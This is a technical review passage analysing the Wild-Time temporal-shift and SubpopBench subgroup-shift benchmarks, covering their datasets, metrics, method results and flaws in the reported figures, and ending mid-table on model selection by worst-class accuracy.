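| Task | Input | Label | Training period | Test period | Training examples | Test examples |
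|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | Portrait from a US high school yearbook | Male or female | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 | 14,901 | 21,439 |
| FMoW-Time | Satellite image | One of 62 land uses | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 | 76,863 | 42,023 |
| MIMIC-IV readmission | Codes for diagnoses and treatments | Return to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 | 124,907 |
| MIMIC-IV mortality | Codes for diagnoses and treatments | Death in hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 | 116,565 | 124,907 |
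| HuffPost | News headline | One of 11 news categories | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 | 35,558 | 24,397 |
| arXiv | Title of a research paper | One of 172 subject categories | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 | 1,017,448 | 927,449 |

The metric is accuracy, except for mortality prediction, where it is AUC because few patients die in hospital. To protect privacy, the hospital records give only a three-year period for each admission, so the two MIMIC-IV tasks have just two training periods and two test periods.

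The years for FMoW-Time were worked out by adding up the number of images per year. The Wild-Time paper's main text gives 2002 to 2015 for training and 2016 to 2017 for testing, but the stated totals match only if training ends in 2012. FMoW-Time is easier than FMoW-WILDS because testing starts the year after training ends instead of more than three years later. FMoW-Time also averages over all regions. On Yearbook, the totals seem to count the 828 photos from 1970 in both the training and test sets, which would affect about 4% of the test set.

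Yao and colleagues wanted Wild-Time to include only natural shifts that develop gradually and cause a large drop in performance. They rejected a weather dataset because time made little difference. A model trained on earlier months classified later rainfall with 46.1% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for one trained on all months. They also rejected a dataset on how strongly drugs bind to proteins. The correlation between predictions and measurements fell from 0.72 with all years in training to 0.36 without the later ones, but most of the drop came suddenly in 2017.

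Wild-Time chose the split year for each dataset to make the drop in performance from past to future data as large as possible. It tried splits with between 40% and 80% of the data on the training side, ran ERM on each, and kept the one with the largest drop. HuffPost covers only seven years, so it has few possible splits, but Yearbook has dozens. ERM's accuracy on Yearbook varies by about six points between runs, so the largest drop among that many splits is probably partly due to chance.

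### A fixed split and a stream

Wild-Time has two ways of evaluating a model. The main one, Eval-Fix, trains it once on the early period and tests it on every later year. If $R_t$ is its performance in year $t$ and $\mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}$ is the set of test years, the two scores are

$$\text{Avg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}} R_t, \qquad \text{Worst} = \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}^{\text{test}}} R_t$$

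Each year counts equally. On HuffPost, the 3,890 headlines from 2018 have as much influence on the average as the 11,721 from 2016.

Few organisations would leave a model unchanged for 43 years, as the Yearbook split does. The other evaluation, Eval-Stream, updates the model every year and tests each version on the next $K$ years. Writing $R_{i,j}$ for the performance in year $j$ of the model updated through year $i$,

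$$\text{Avg}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|K} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \sum_{j=i+1}^{i+K} R_{i,j}, \qquad \text{Worst}_{\text{stream}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} \min_{i < j \le i+K} R_{i,j}$$

Suppose $K = 2$. The model updated through 2014 scores 78% on 2015 and 74% on 2016, and the model updated through 2015 scores 80% on 2016 and 76% on 2017. The average score is 77%. The worst-time score is the average of each model's lower score, 74% and 76%, which is 75%. In Wild-Time, $K$ is ten years for Yearbook, six for FMoW-Time and arXiv, three for HuffPost, and one three-year period for the hospital tasks.

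Yao and colleagues report that the stream leads to much the same conclusions as the fixed split. They also report that methods such as CORAL and IRM beat methods designed for data streams in more cases, but they list half of the tasks (FMoW-Time, HuffPost and arXiv) as exceptions. The comparison isn't quite even, since they didn't limit how much old data methods such as CORAL and IRM could keep.

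### Turning years into domains

CORAL, IRM and Group DRO need data divided into domains. Wild-Time uses sliding windows of years as domains rather than single years, because two neighbouring years may have practically the same distribution, in which case a model learns nothing from comparing them. With $T$ years and windows of length $L$, there are $T - L + 1$ domains. HuffPost has four training years and a window length of two, so its domains are 2012–2013, 2013–2014 and 2014–2015. The methods are called CORAL-T, IRM-T and Group DRO-T when they use these windows.

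These versions had higher average performance on the later years than the original ones in 13 of 18 comparisons, usually by less than two points. However, training draws equally from every window, whatever its size, and the first and last years belong to fewer windows than those in the middle. On HuffPost, headlines from 2015 make up 33% of the training data but only about 18% of the draws, so these versions give the most recent year less weight than ERM does, even though they are meant to prepare a model for 2016.

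The effect could be much larger on FMoW-Time, where 74% of the training images come from 2010 to 2012. Three-year windows over the whole training period would cut those years' share of the draws to about 28%, and the rest would go to a small number of older images. The exact figure is uncertain because the listed settings include only three windows for this dataset, while the formula gives nine.

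### How much of the drop is due to time

The table shows ERM's results on held-out data from the training years and on data from later years. For the last column, Yao and colleagues trained on data from all years and tested on the same later years, much like the mixed-to-test comparison in WILDS.

| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
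| Yearbook | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| FMoW-Time | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| Mortality (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
| HuffPost | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| arXiv | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |

The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but these drops average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original performance. The 20% figure may refer to the worst test year, when the average drop is 17.7 points, or 22%. Or it may come from an earlier version of the benchmark that still included the drug data.

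On five of the tasks, training on all years removes most of the drop, so the later examples don't seem to be much harder in themselves. But these figures may be somewhat too high, because the test set contains every example from the later years and the mixed training data may have included some of them.

On readmission, by contrast, adding data from the later years lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 57.2%, although the paper says mixed training did much better on every task. The drop in readmission accuracy from past to future data may therefore have little to do with training on the wrong years.

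The readmission scores are also hard to trust because a method could gain several points just by predicting the more common outcome more often. In an experiment with a third of the usual training data, mixup and LISA both scored exactly 30.29% in the worse test period, with no variation between runs. They almost certainly made the same prediction for every patient in that period. If so, the opposite prediction would have scored 69.7%, which is better than ERM did in either test period with the full training data. AUC would have been a better metric here too.

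We can't learn much about HuffPost from the same experiment, because every method, including ERM, fell to between 11% and 17%, even on headlines from the training years. The experiment used about 12,000 headlines and a pretrained language model, so a fault in training more likely explains this than a lack of data.

### The fixed-split results

Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods. Besides ERM and methods that compare domains, they included four from continual learning, which studies models that learn from a stream of data:

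- **Fine-tuning** trains on one year after another, always starting from the model of the previous year.
- **Elastic weight consolidation (EWC)** does the same but penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier years. Its objective in a new year is $\ell(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_k F_k (\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{old}})^2$, where $F_k$ estimates the importance of parameter $k$.
- **Synaptic intelligence (SI)** is similar, but keeps track of each parameter's importance during training.
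- **A-GEM** stores some old examples, here 1,000, and adjusts each update so that it doesn't make the model worse on them on average.

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages the parameters that a model passes through during training. The table gives average performance on the later years, with the standard deviation over three runs in brackets. It omits the two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SwAV, because they apply only to the image tasks and performed worse than ERM on both.

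| Method | Yearbook | FMoW-Time | Readmission | Mortality | HuffPost | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 (6.2) | 54.1 (0.3) | 61.3 (3.5) | 72.9 (9.0) | 70.4 (1.2) | 45.9 (1.0) |
| Group DRO-T | 77.1 (1.7) | 43.9 (0.6) | 56.1 (4.4) | 76.9 (4.7) | 69.5 (0.5) | 39.1 (0.5) |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 (2.2) | 49.4 (0.4) | 57.3 (4.5) | 78.0 (2.6) | 70.1 (0.6) | 42.3 (0.6) |
| IRM-T | 80.5 (3.5) | 45.0 (1.2) | 56.5 (3.4) | 76.2 (6.3) | 70.2 (1.1) | 35.8 (0.9) |
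| LISA | 83.7 (4.6) | 52.3 (0.4) | 56.9 (1.0) | 76.3 (8.9) | 70.0 (0.6) | 47.8 (0.5) |
| Mixup | 76.7 (1.4) | 53.7 (0.5) | 58.8 (4.0) | 73.7 (7.8) | 71.2 (1.2) | 45.1 (0.7) |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 (1.5) | 44.2 (0.6) | 62.2 (3.7) | 63.4 (1.9) | 69.6 (0.1) | 50.3 (0.4) |
| EWC | 80.1 (0.2) | 44.0 (0.7) | 66.4 (0.1) | 62.1 (1.5) | 69.4 (1.0) | 50.4 (0.1) |
| SI | 78.7 (3.8) | 44.3 (1.0) | 62.6 (3.3) | 61.8 (0.6) | 70.5 (0.3) | 50.2 (0.4) |
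| A-GEM | 81.0 (1.4) | 44.1 (0.7) | 64.0 (0.1) | 61.8 (0.3) | 70.2 (0.5) | 50.3 (0.4) |
| SWA | 84.3 (3.1) | 54.1 (0.2) | 59.9 (5.5) | 69.5 (1.6) | 71.0 (0.1) | 44.4 (0.8) |

No method beats ERM on every dataset. On HuffPost, all 11 methods are within two points of each other. On Yearbook, SWA and LISA lead ERM by more than four points. Neither lead is convincing, because each method was run three times and the results varied widely between runs.

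The differences on FMoW-Time are large and consistent. Group DRO-T scores 10 points below ERM on the later images, but this has little to do with the shift, because it also scores 11.5 points lower on held-out images from the training years (46.6% compared with 58.1%). IRM-T scores 9 points below ERM on the later images. Both methods have smaller shift gaps than ERM (2.7 points for Group DRO-T and 1.6 for IRM-T, compared with 4.0), but this is no use because they are less accurate in both periods.

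Part of this loss comes from how the windows were constructed. When Yao and colleagues used windows that don't overlap, Group DRO-T rose to 48.7% and IRM-T to 49.7%. Both remained below ERM, but a change of nearly five points is larger than most of the differences between methods in this benchmark. On the other tasks, overlapping windows generally worked better.

On the mortality task, CORAL-T, Group DRO-T, LISA and IRM-T all score between three and five points higher than ERM. These leads are weak evidence that invariance helps with medical records, because ERM's standard deviation is 9 points and CORAL-T's lead of 5.1 points has a standard error of about 5.4. In the worse of the two test periods, ERM scored higher than CORAL-T, at 65.8 versus 64.8.

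ERM's runs on mortality score almost the same on the training years, with a standard deviation of only 0.6. They differ mainly on later patients, as the runs on Camelyon17 differed mainly at the new hospital. Wild-Time chooses settings using held-out data from the training years, so the selection process doesn't favour runs that will still perform well in later years.

The results of Yao and colleagues only partly support their claim that continual learning methods do worse than methods based on invariance on every task other than Yearbook. Continual learning does more than 10 points worse on mortality and mostly does worse on FMoW-Time. On HuffPost, the scores of the two kinds of method overlap. On arXiv and readmission, all four continual learning methods beat Group DRO-T, CORAL-T, IRM-T, LISA and mixup.

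### Why fine-tuning helps on arXiv

The strongest evidence that a method can beat ERM on Wild-Time comes from the arXiv dataset, where fine-tuning scored 4.4 points higher than ERM, with very little variation between runs. It also led by 3.5 points with BERT and 4.5 with ALBERT, two other language models. Training ERM on all years raised its score by 6.2 points, and fine-tuning achieved about 70% of that gain without seeing any titles from the test period.

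EWC, SI and A-GEM score within 0.2 points of plain fine-tuning on arXiv. These methods are designed to keep a model from forgetting old tasks, but remembering papers from 2007 has little value for a model that will classify papers from 2020. Fine-tuning scores 2.4 points lower than ERM on the training years but beats it by more than that on the later ones. This advantage seems to come from the order of training, which ends with the most recent year and so gives that year the most influence on the final model.

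Subject categories are a case where recent data should matter. Yao and colleagues give the example of "neural network attack", which was at first mostly a phrase from computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Suppose that titles with this phrase are equally common every year, and that the share belonging to machine learning rises steadily:

| Year | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (test) |
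|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Security | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% |

ERM averages over the five training years and gives machine learning a 40% probability, so it predicts security and is right only 30% of the time in 2017. Fine-tuning gives machine learning a probability closer to 60%, so it predicts machine learning and is right 70% of the time.

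On FMoW-Time, a land-use category probably looks much the same from one year to the next, and training on all years added less than four points. Favouring recent images can therefore improve performance only a little, while making poor use of older images can reduce it a lot.

### Why invariance discards a trend

Methods based on invariance do badly in the arXiv example because the meaning of "neural network attack" changes from year to year. The best prediction for the phrase is 20% in one year and 60% in another, so IRM should learn to ignore it and rely on other words. If each year is a group, Group DRO predicts a probability of 50%, because any other value has a higher loss in at least one year. The share rises by 10 points every year, but both methods ignore this trend, the only pattern that would have allowed a correct prediction for 2017.

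A model could use this pattern by fitting a line to the yearly shares and extending it to 70%. None of the 13 methods in Wild-Time does anything like this, although the paper is partly motivated by the possibility of extrapolating from past trends. CORAL-T, IRM-T and Group DRO-T ignore the order of the windows, so shuffling the windows would leave their training objectives unchanged. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025), which studies records in tables, criticises Wild-Time for turning a continuous change into a shift between separate domains.

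Extrapolation is also risky, because trends can reverse. On Yearbook, models did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on photos from 1981 to 1986, even though the later photos are further from the training years. Fashions may have moved away from those of the training period and then partly returned. If so, a model that extended the trend of the early 1980s would have expected the later photos to differ even more from the training photos, when they actually differed less. Ignoring an unstable feature makes sense if its next change is unpredictable, but it wastes information if the change is steady.

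Yao and colleagues suggest a compromise in which a model would learn relations that are stable within a limited period and update them as they change. It would also use labelled data from the recent past and unlabelled data from the present. How to do this is an open problem.

Giving recent examples more weight is a simpler option. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes the features of models already trained for Wild-Time and fits a new classifier on top, weighting each example by when it was collected. On Yearbook, this improved accuracy for many of the original training methods, but Group DRO and SwAV stayed about the same. The experiment covers only Yearbook, partly because trained models for the other datasets weren't available.

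Changes in accuracy over time can be hard to interpret. On Yearbook, low accuracy in the early 1980s could mean that the model was out of date, or that photos from those years are harder for any model to classify. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes metrics intended to separate a model's adaptation from the difficulty of the data, and tests them on Yearbook and FMoW-Time. The choice of network could also matter. ERM's accuracy on FMoW-Time ranged from 48.0% to 54.1% across three standard image networks. *Drift Happens* (2026) compares families of networks on several kinds of data under a single protocol.

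FINO deliberately removes information about the year, but its success on FMoW is compatible with the case against invariance because the shift there is mostly covariate shift. The sensor or the conditions in which a satellite image was taken can indicate the year, but a shopping mall is still a shopping mall, so a model loses little by discarding those signs. The changing meaning of "neural network attack" is concept shift, which a model has to follow to stay accurate. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that Wild-Time doesn't separate the two kinds of shift, so a user can't tell from its scores alone which kind of method a new dataset needs.

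## Chest X-rays, clinical notes and subgroup shift (SubpopBench)

SubpopBench classifies its datasets by the kinds of subpopulation shift they contain, so its results can show which methods suit each kind. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023; not the GLUE-X team) tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical data, training more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, chose the best one on the validation set and reran it with three random seeds.

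Four of the datasets are medical. MIMIC-CXR contains chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays from Stanford. In both, the task is to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, and the attribute combines race (White, Black or other) with gender. CXRMultisite merges the two collections for detecting pneumonia. The benchmark selects its images so that 90% of the pneumonia cases come from Boston and 90% of the healthy patients come from Stanford. In MIMICNotes, the task is to use word frequencies in the notes from a patient's first 48 hours in hospital to predict whether the patient will die.

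| Dataset | Label | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest training group | Kinds of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 | Spurious correlation, class imbalance |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 196 | Spurious correlation |
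| CXRMultisite | Pneumonia or not | Hospital | 338,134 | 574 | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CheXpert | Abnormality or none | Race and gender | 167,093 | 506 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 148,304 | 1,003 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance |
| MIMICNotes | Death or survival | Gender | 16,149 | 676 | Class imbalance |
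| MIMIC-CXR | Abnormality or none | Race and gender | 303,591 | 7,846 | Attribute imbalance |
| MultiNLI | Relation between two sentences | Negation | 206,175 | 1,521 | Attribute imbalance |
| NICO++ | One of 60 objects | Context, such as grass or water | 62,657 | 0 | Attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalization |
| ImageNetBG | One of 9 objects | Background (unlabelled) | 183,006 | – | Attribute generalization |
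| Living17 | One of 17 kinds of animal | Subtype (unlabelled) | 39,780 | – | Attribute generalization |

### An attribute term and a class term

The classification comes from a decomposition of the model's prediction. Yang and colleagues assume that core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate the label reliably, and attributes $a$ together describe an input $x$ completely. In an X-ray, the core features would be the visible state of the lungs, and an attribute could be the hospital. Bayes' rule gives

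$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}}, a \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}}, a)}\, P(y)$$

Splitting the numerator and the denominator into a part for the core features and a part for the attributes then gives

$$P(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{core features}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})}}_{\text{attribute term}} \cdot \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class term}}$$

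The framework assumes that the first factor is the same in training and testing, so only the attribute and class terms can cause a shift.

Suppose the lungs alone suggest a 30% probability of pneumonia, which is the product of the first and third factors. As in CXRMultisite, 90% of pneumonia cases and 10% of healthy patients come from Boston. The attribute term for a Boston X-ray is then

$$\frac{0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.9}{0.34} \approx 2.65$$

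which raises the probability to 79%. For a Stanford X-ray the term is about 0.15, and the probability falls to 4.5%. Two patients with identical lungs therefore get opposite diagnoses.

Yang and colleagues define four basic kinds of shift:

| Shift | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute imbalance | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) \gg P(a' \mid y, x_{\text{core}})$ | The two are equal |
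| Class imbalance | $P(y) \gg P(y')$ | The two are equal |
| Attribute generalization | $P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}}) = 0$ for some attribute values | Those values occur |

Boston in the example is a spurious correlation. Attribute imbalance means that an attribute value is rare, as when a dataset has few X-rays of Black women, and class imbalance means that a label is rare. Attribute generalization is mostly the same as domain generalization, since the test data include attribute values that were missing from training.

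### Where the formula breaks down

Only two of the four shifts follow from the formula. If Black women appear in 5% of the X-rays of healthy patients and 5% of those of sick patients, the attribute term for this group is 0.05/0.05, or 1. It is also 1 for every other group, however common. Attribute imbalance alone therefore doesn't change the ideal prediction. A real network may still do badly on the rare group because it has seen few examples of it, but the formula doesn't describe this effect of limited data.

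For an attribute value that never occurs in training, the term is 0/0 and the formula gives no prediction. NICO++ has a milder version of this problem, because some objects are missing only from certain contexts. If the training set has no photos of an animal in water, the term for that animal in water is zero, and an ideal classifier would never predict that animal for a photo taken in water.

The formula can also give probabilities above 100% when there are several attributes. Yang and colleagues write the attribute term as a product of one term per attribute, assuming that the attributes are independent both overall and within each label. Suppose the example had a second attribute, a type of scanner used for 90% of the pneumonia cases and 10% of the healthy patients, which is independent of the hospital within each label. The correct probability of pneumonia for a patient with both attributes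 would be 97%, but the product formula gives $0.3 \times 2.65^2$, or 210%.

The two assumptions conflict. If two attributes both depend on the label, they also tend to occur together, so they can't be independent overall. With binary labels and attributes, both assumptions hold only if at most one attribute is related to the label, and then there is no need to split the term. Working with odds easily fixes the error, because each attribute then multiplies the odds by 9 and the attributes only need to be independent within each label. But even that independence is doubtful in real data. Some comments mention several identities because of their topic, and scanners, patients and procedures usually vary together across hospitals.

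Yang and colleagues measure the strength of a spurious correlation by the normalized mutual information between attribute $A$ and label $Y$:

$$\frac{2\, I(A;Y)}{H(Y) + H(A)}$$

Here $I$ is the information the two variables share and $H$ is the entropy of each. The result is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 for perfectly correlated ones. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds but only 0.13 for CXRMultisite, where the odds of pneumonia are about 81 times higher in Boston than at Stanford. The CXRMultisite value is low because pneumonia is rare in the dataset, not because the correlation is weak. The measure also ignores whether a network can recognize the attribute from the input, as Yang and colleagues point out. For these reasons, the four kinds of shift are more useful for roughly describing a dataset than for predicting which method will work.

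### Results without group labels

SubpopBench's main comparison assumes that attributes are unlabelled in both the training and validation sets. Methods that need groups then treat each class as a group. Group DRO gives more weight to whichever class has the higher loss, so it becomes a form of class balancing. LISA loses its advantage over ordinary mixup and scores the same on all 12 datasets. The comparison leaves out IRM and CORAL, which can't run without attribute labels.

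The next table gives worst-group accuracy on nine of the datasets. CRT (classifier retraining) retrains the last layer, as DFR does, but on class-balanced training data instead of validation data.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Class resampling | JTT | LfF | DFR | CRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 70.0 | 71.2 | 75.0 | 89.0 | 76.3 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 74.1 | 48.3 | 53.0 | 73.7 | 69.6 |
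| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 72.3 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 60.4 | 13.7 | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 51.0 | 42.2 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 64.9 | 62.2 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 57.3 | 63.8 | 65.4 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 38.0 | 33.3 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 74.4 | 78.2 |

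DFR has the best average, 7.5 points above ERM, but all of this gain comes from Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert. On the other six datasets together, it does slightly worse than ERM. On MIMIC-CXR, the best method tested, focal loss, reaches 68.7%, only 0.1 points above ERM.

Even DFR's 20-point gain on Waterbirds depends on how the benchmark was built. DFR retrains its last layer on the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, so it learns from data without the spurious correlation even though it has no group labels. CRT retrains on the skewed training data and scores 76.3%. On CelebA, whose validation set isn't artificially balanced, DFR does no better than class resampling.

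The NICO++ scores are too noisy to rank methods. CRT scored 33.3% on the worst group in all three runs. Each group was intended to have 50 test photos, but accuracy on 50 photos is always a multiple of 2%. The worst group must therefore be smaller, and its score may depend on a handful of photos.

On CivilComments, the best method is a mild form of class reweighting that uses the square root of the usual weights. It reached 68.6%, compared with 63.2% for ERM. These results aren't directly comparable with those from WILDS. SubpopBench has 71,854 test comments, exactly the sum of the WILDS counts for the eight identities, so it seems to count a comment once for each identity mentioned and to leave out comments that mention none. About 17.5% of its comments are toxic, compared with 11.3% of WILDS training comments, so there is less class imbalance to correct.

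The table leaves out three more datasets because their numbers in the paper's summary don't seem to be worst-group accuracies. In the version of the experiment with group labels, the summary lists ERM at 28.2% on Living17, 83.1% on MIMICNotes and 50.1% on CXRMultisite. The detailed tables for the same experiment list worst-group accuracies of 8.7%, 18.7% and 0.0%. The Living17 column matches average accuracy exactly, but the source of the other two is unclear. The paper's overall averages include all three.

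### What class balancing does on CheXpert

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 74.7%, its largest gain on any of the nine datasets. But class resampling, CRT and DFR all came within 1.5 points of that result, so the gain is unlikely to come from anything specific to Group DRO. About 90% of the X-rays show some abnormality, and ERM often misclassifies the healthy ones. Balancing the classes makes a model more likely to classify an X-ray as healthy, much as it made the comment filter more likely to classify a comment as toxic.

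The detailed results in the next table can be used to check this explanation. They come from a version of the experiment with group labels in the validation set only. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. Precision is the share of a class's predictions that are correct, and the table gives the lower of the two classes' precisions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

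| Dataset and method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | AUC | Lowest precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ERM | 88.6 | 41.7 | 85.4 | 42.3 | 5.0 |
| CheXpert, Group DRO | 79.0 | 75.1 | 86.3 | 28.5 | 22.0 |
| MIMICNotes, ERM | 91.1 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 60.3 | 2.2 |
| MIMICNotes, CRT | 77.8 | 73.1 | 84.3 | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| Waterbirds, ERM | 84.1 | 69.1 | 91.0 | 60.7 | 12.9 |
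| Waterbirds, DFR | 92.2 | 89.0 | 96.8 | 78.4 | 6.8 |

On CheXpert, AUC rose by less than a point while worst-group accuracy rose by 33 points. On MIMICNotes, AUC fell slightly while worst-group accuracy tripled. The models rank patients about as well as before and mainly apply a different cut-off. A hospital could change the cut-off without retraining the model.

Group DRO also did little to reduce differences between races or genders. Calculations from the averages show that ERM recognized about 47% of all healthy patients in CheXpert, and Group DRO about 80%. Both figures are about five points above the same method's result for its worst group. Nearly all of the gain therefore comes from recognizing the rare class better as a whole, and hardly any from narrowing the gap between groups. CheXpert's normalized mutual information is also below 0.001, so its high $K$ in the study by Bell and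 colleagues may reflect class imbalance more than a spurious correlation.

On CheXpert, LfF had an AUC of 30.5% in the experiment with group labels, well below the 50% expected from random scores. It seems to have given so much weight to exceptions that it learned something close to the opposite of the task.

### The price in precision

Across their trained models, Yang and colleagues found that higher worst-group accuracy tends to go with lower precision on the worst class, which they call a fundamental trade-off. Among 1,000 CheXpert X-rays, 100 of them from healthy patients, ERM would correctly clear about 47 healthy patients and wrongly clear about 60 sick ones. Group DRO would clear about 80 healthy patients but also about 190 sick ones, so a hospital that chose its model by worst-group accuracy alone would send home about three times as many sick patients.

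The calibration error rises for the same reason. If sick patients outnumber healthy ones nine to one, balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds of being healthy by nine. A patient with a 10% chance of being healthy then gets a predicted probability of 50%. Dividing the predicted odds by nine would largely correct the probabilities, but would also undo most of the gain in worst-group accuracy.

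DFR avoided this trade-off on Waterbirds, where it improved worst-group accuracy, precision, calibration and AUC. It made the model rely less on the background, which removes errors of both kinds, whereas changing the cut-off exchanges one kind for the other. A method that raises both worst-group accuracy and AUC has probably helped the model learn something useful about the task. If AUC stays the same, it is worth checking whether ERM with a different cut-off does just as well.

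### When class balancing finds the hospital

In CXRMultisite, fewer than 2% of the patients have pneumonia. Even in Boston, where most of the cases come from, only about 13% do, so ERM predicts no pneumonia for every patient at both hospitals. It has an average accuracy of 98.3% but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

In the summary without group labels, CRT improves on ERM, from 50.1 to 61.8. This is not a gain in worst-group accuracy, because the same column in the version with group labels contains a different measure.

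Balancing the classes makes the two labels equally common and multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 58. For a model that predicts from the hospital alone, the predicted probability of pneumonia rises from 13% to 90% in Boston and from 0.2% to 10% at Stanford. It would therefore diagnose everyone in Boston with pneumonia and nobody at Stanford. It would classify about 90% of each class correctly, but misclassify every healthy patient in Boston and every pneumonia case at Stanford.

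The trained models do almost exactly this. With group labels in the validation set only, CRT averaged 90.2% over the two classes and 51.2% over the four groups, and scored 1.1% on the worst group. DFR and Group DRO scored nearly the same. Class balancing fixed the class imbalance, which exposed the spurious correlation. That correlation had been harmless to ERM only because ERM never predicted pneumonia.

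Hospital labels in the training data helped, but results stayed poor. The best method, a variant of CRT that reweights the groups, reached 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points across runs. The training set has only 574 images of pneumonia at Stanford. If the proportions are the same in the other splits, the validation set has about 34 and the test set about 68. These are few images for learning what pneumonia looks like at Stanford, choosing settings or measuring the result. The methods largely fail even though, unlike in Camelyon17, both hospitals appear in the training data.

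### Features and classifier

DFR and CRT both assume that ERM learns good features but combines them badly. To test this, Yang and colleagues trained the features in three ways (ordinary training, balanced sampling and reweighting), then trained the final classifier on each set of features in the same three ways. The table shows how much rebalancing each part changed worst-group accuracy on average, compared with ERM.

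| Main shift in the datasets | Classifier rebalanced | Features rebalanced |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Rebalancing the classifier helps with the same two shifts that follow from the formula. In both, the training frequencies skew the ideal prediction, and new weights can correct it. Neither kind of rebalancing adds examples of attribute values missing from the training data.

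The zero for attribute imbalance is less informative than it looks. Yang and colleagues report results without group labels unless they state otherwise, so this experiment apparently balanced classes rather than groups. That left little to rebalance, since the three classes in MultiNLI are already equally common and the split in MIMIC-CXR is about 60 to 40.

Debiasing methods do help on these two datasets when the training data includes group labels. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 74.4% on MIMIC-CXR and from 66.8% to 76.0% on MultiNLI. The lack of progress on attribute imbalance in the main comparison is therefore partly due to missing group labels. All of these scores, including those for ERM, are somewhat optimistic because this version of the experiment selected models by their worst-group accuracy on the test set.

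The results on these two datasets are also better evidence than the 1.1-point difference in the table for Yang and colleagues' claim that ERM's features are not always sufficient. DFR, which retrains only the last layer, scored 68.9% on MIMIC-CXR and 68.5% on MultiNLI, close to ERM. Group DRO, which trains the whole network, did much better with the same group labels.

Better starting features can also help. Yang and colleagues pretrained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on increasingly large image collections, then fine-tuned it with ERM. Without group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 49.4% with 1.2 million pretraining images to 82.7% with 3.6 billion images from Instagram. The gain on CheXpert was smaller, from 40.4% to 52.5%, evidently because the Instagram photos improved features for chest X-rays less than for birds. DFR stayed between 71% and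 72% on CheXpert regardless of the pretraining.

### Choosing a model by its worst class

Without group labels, a researcher can't select the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Yang and colleagues propose selecting the model whose lowest accuracy on any class is highest, since class labels are always available. Selecting by average accuracy favours models that do poorly on rare groups.

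They tested this by choosing when to stop training and comparing the result with an oracle, which stops where worst-group accuracy on the test set is highest. The numbers are how many percentage points worst-group accuracy fell below the oracle's.

| Selection by | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
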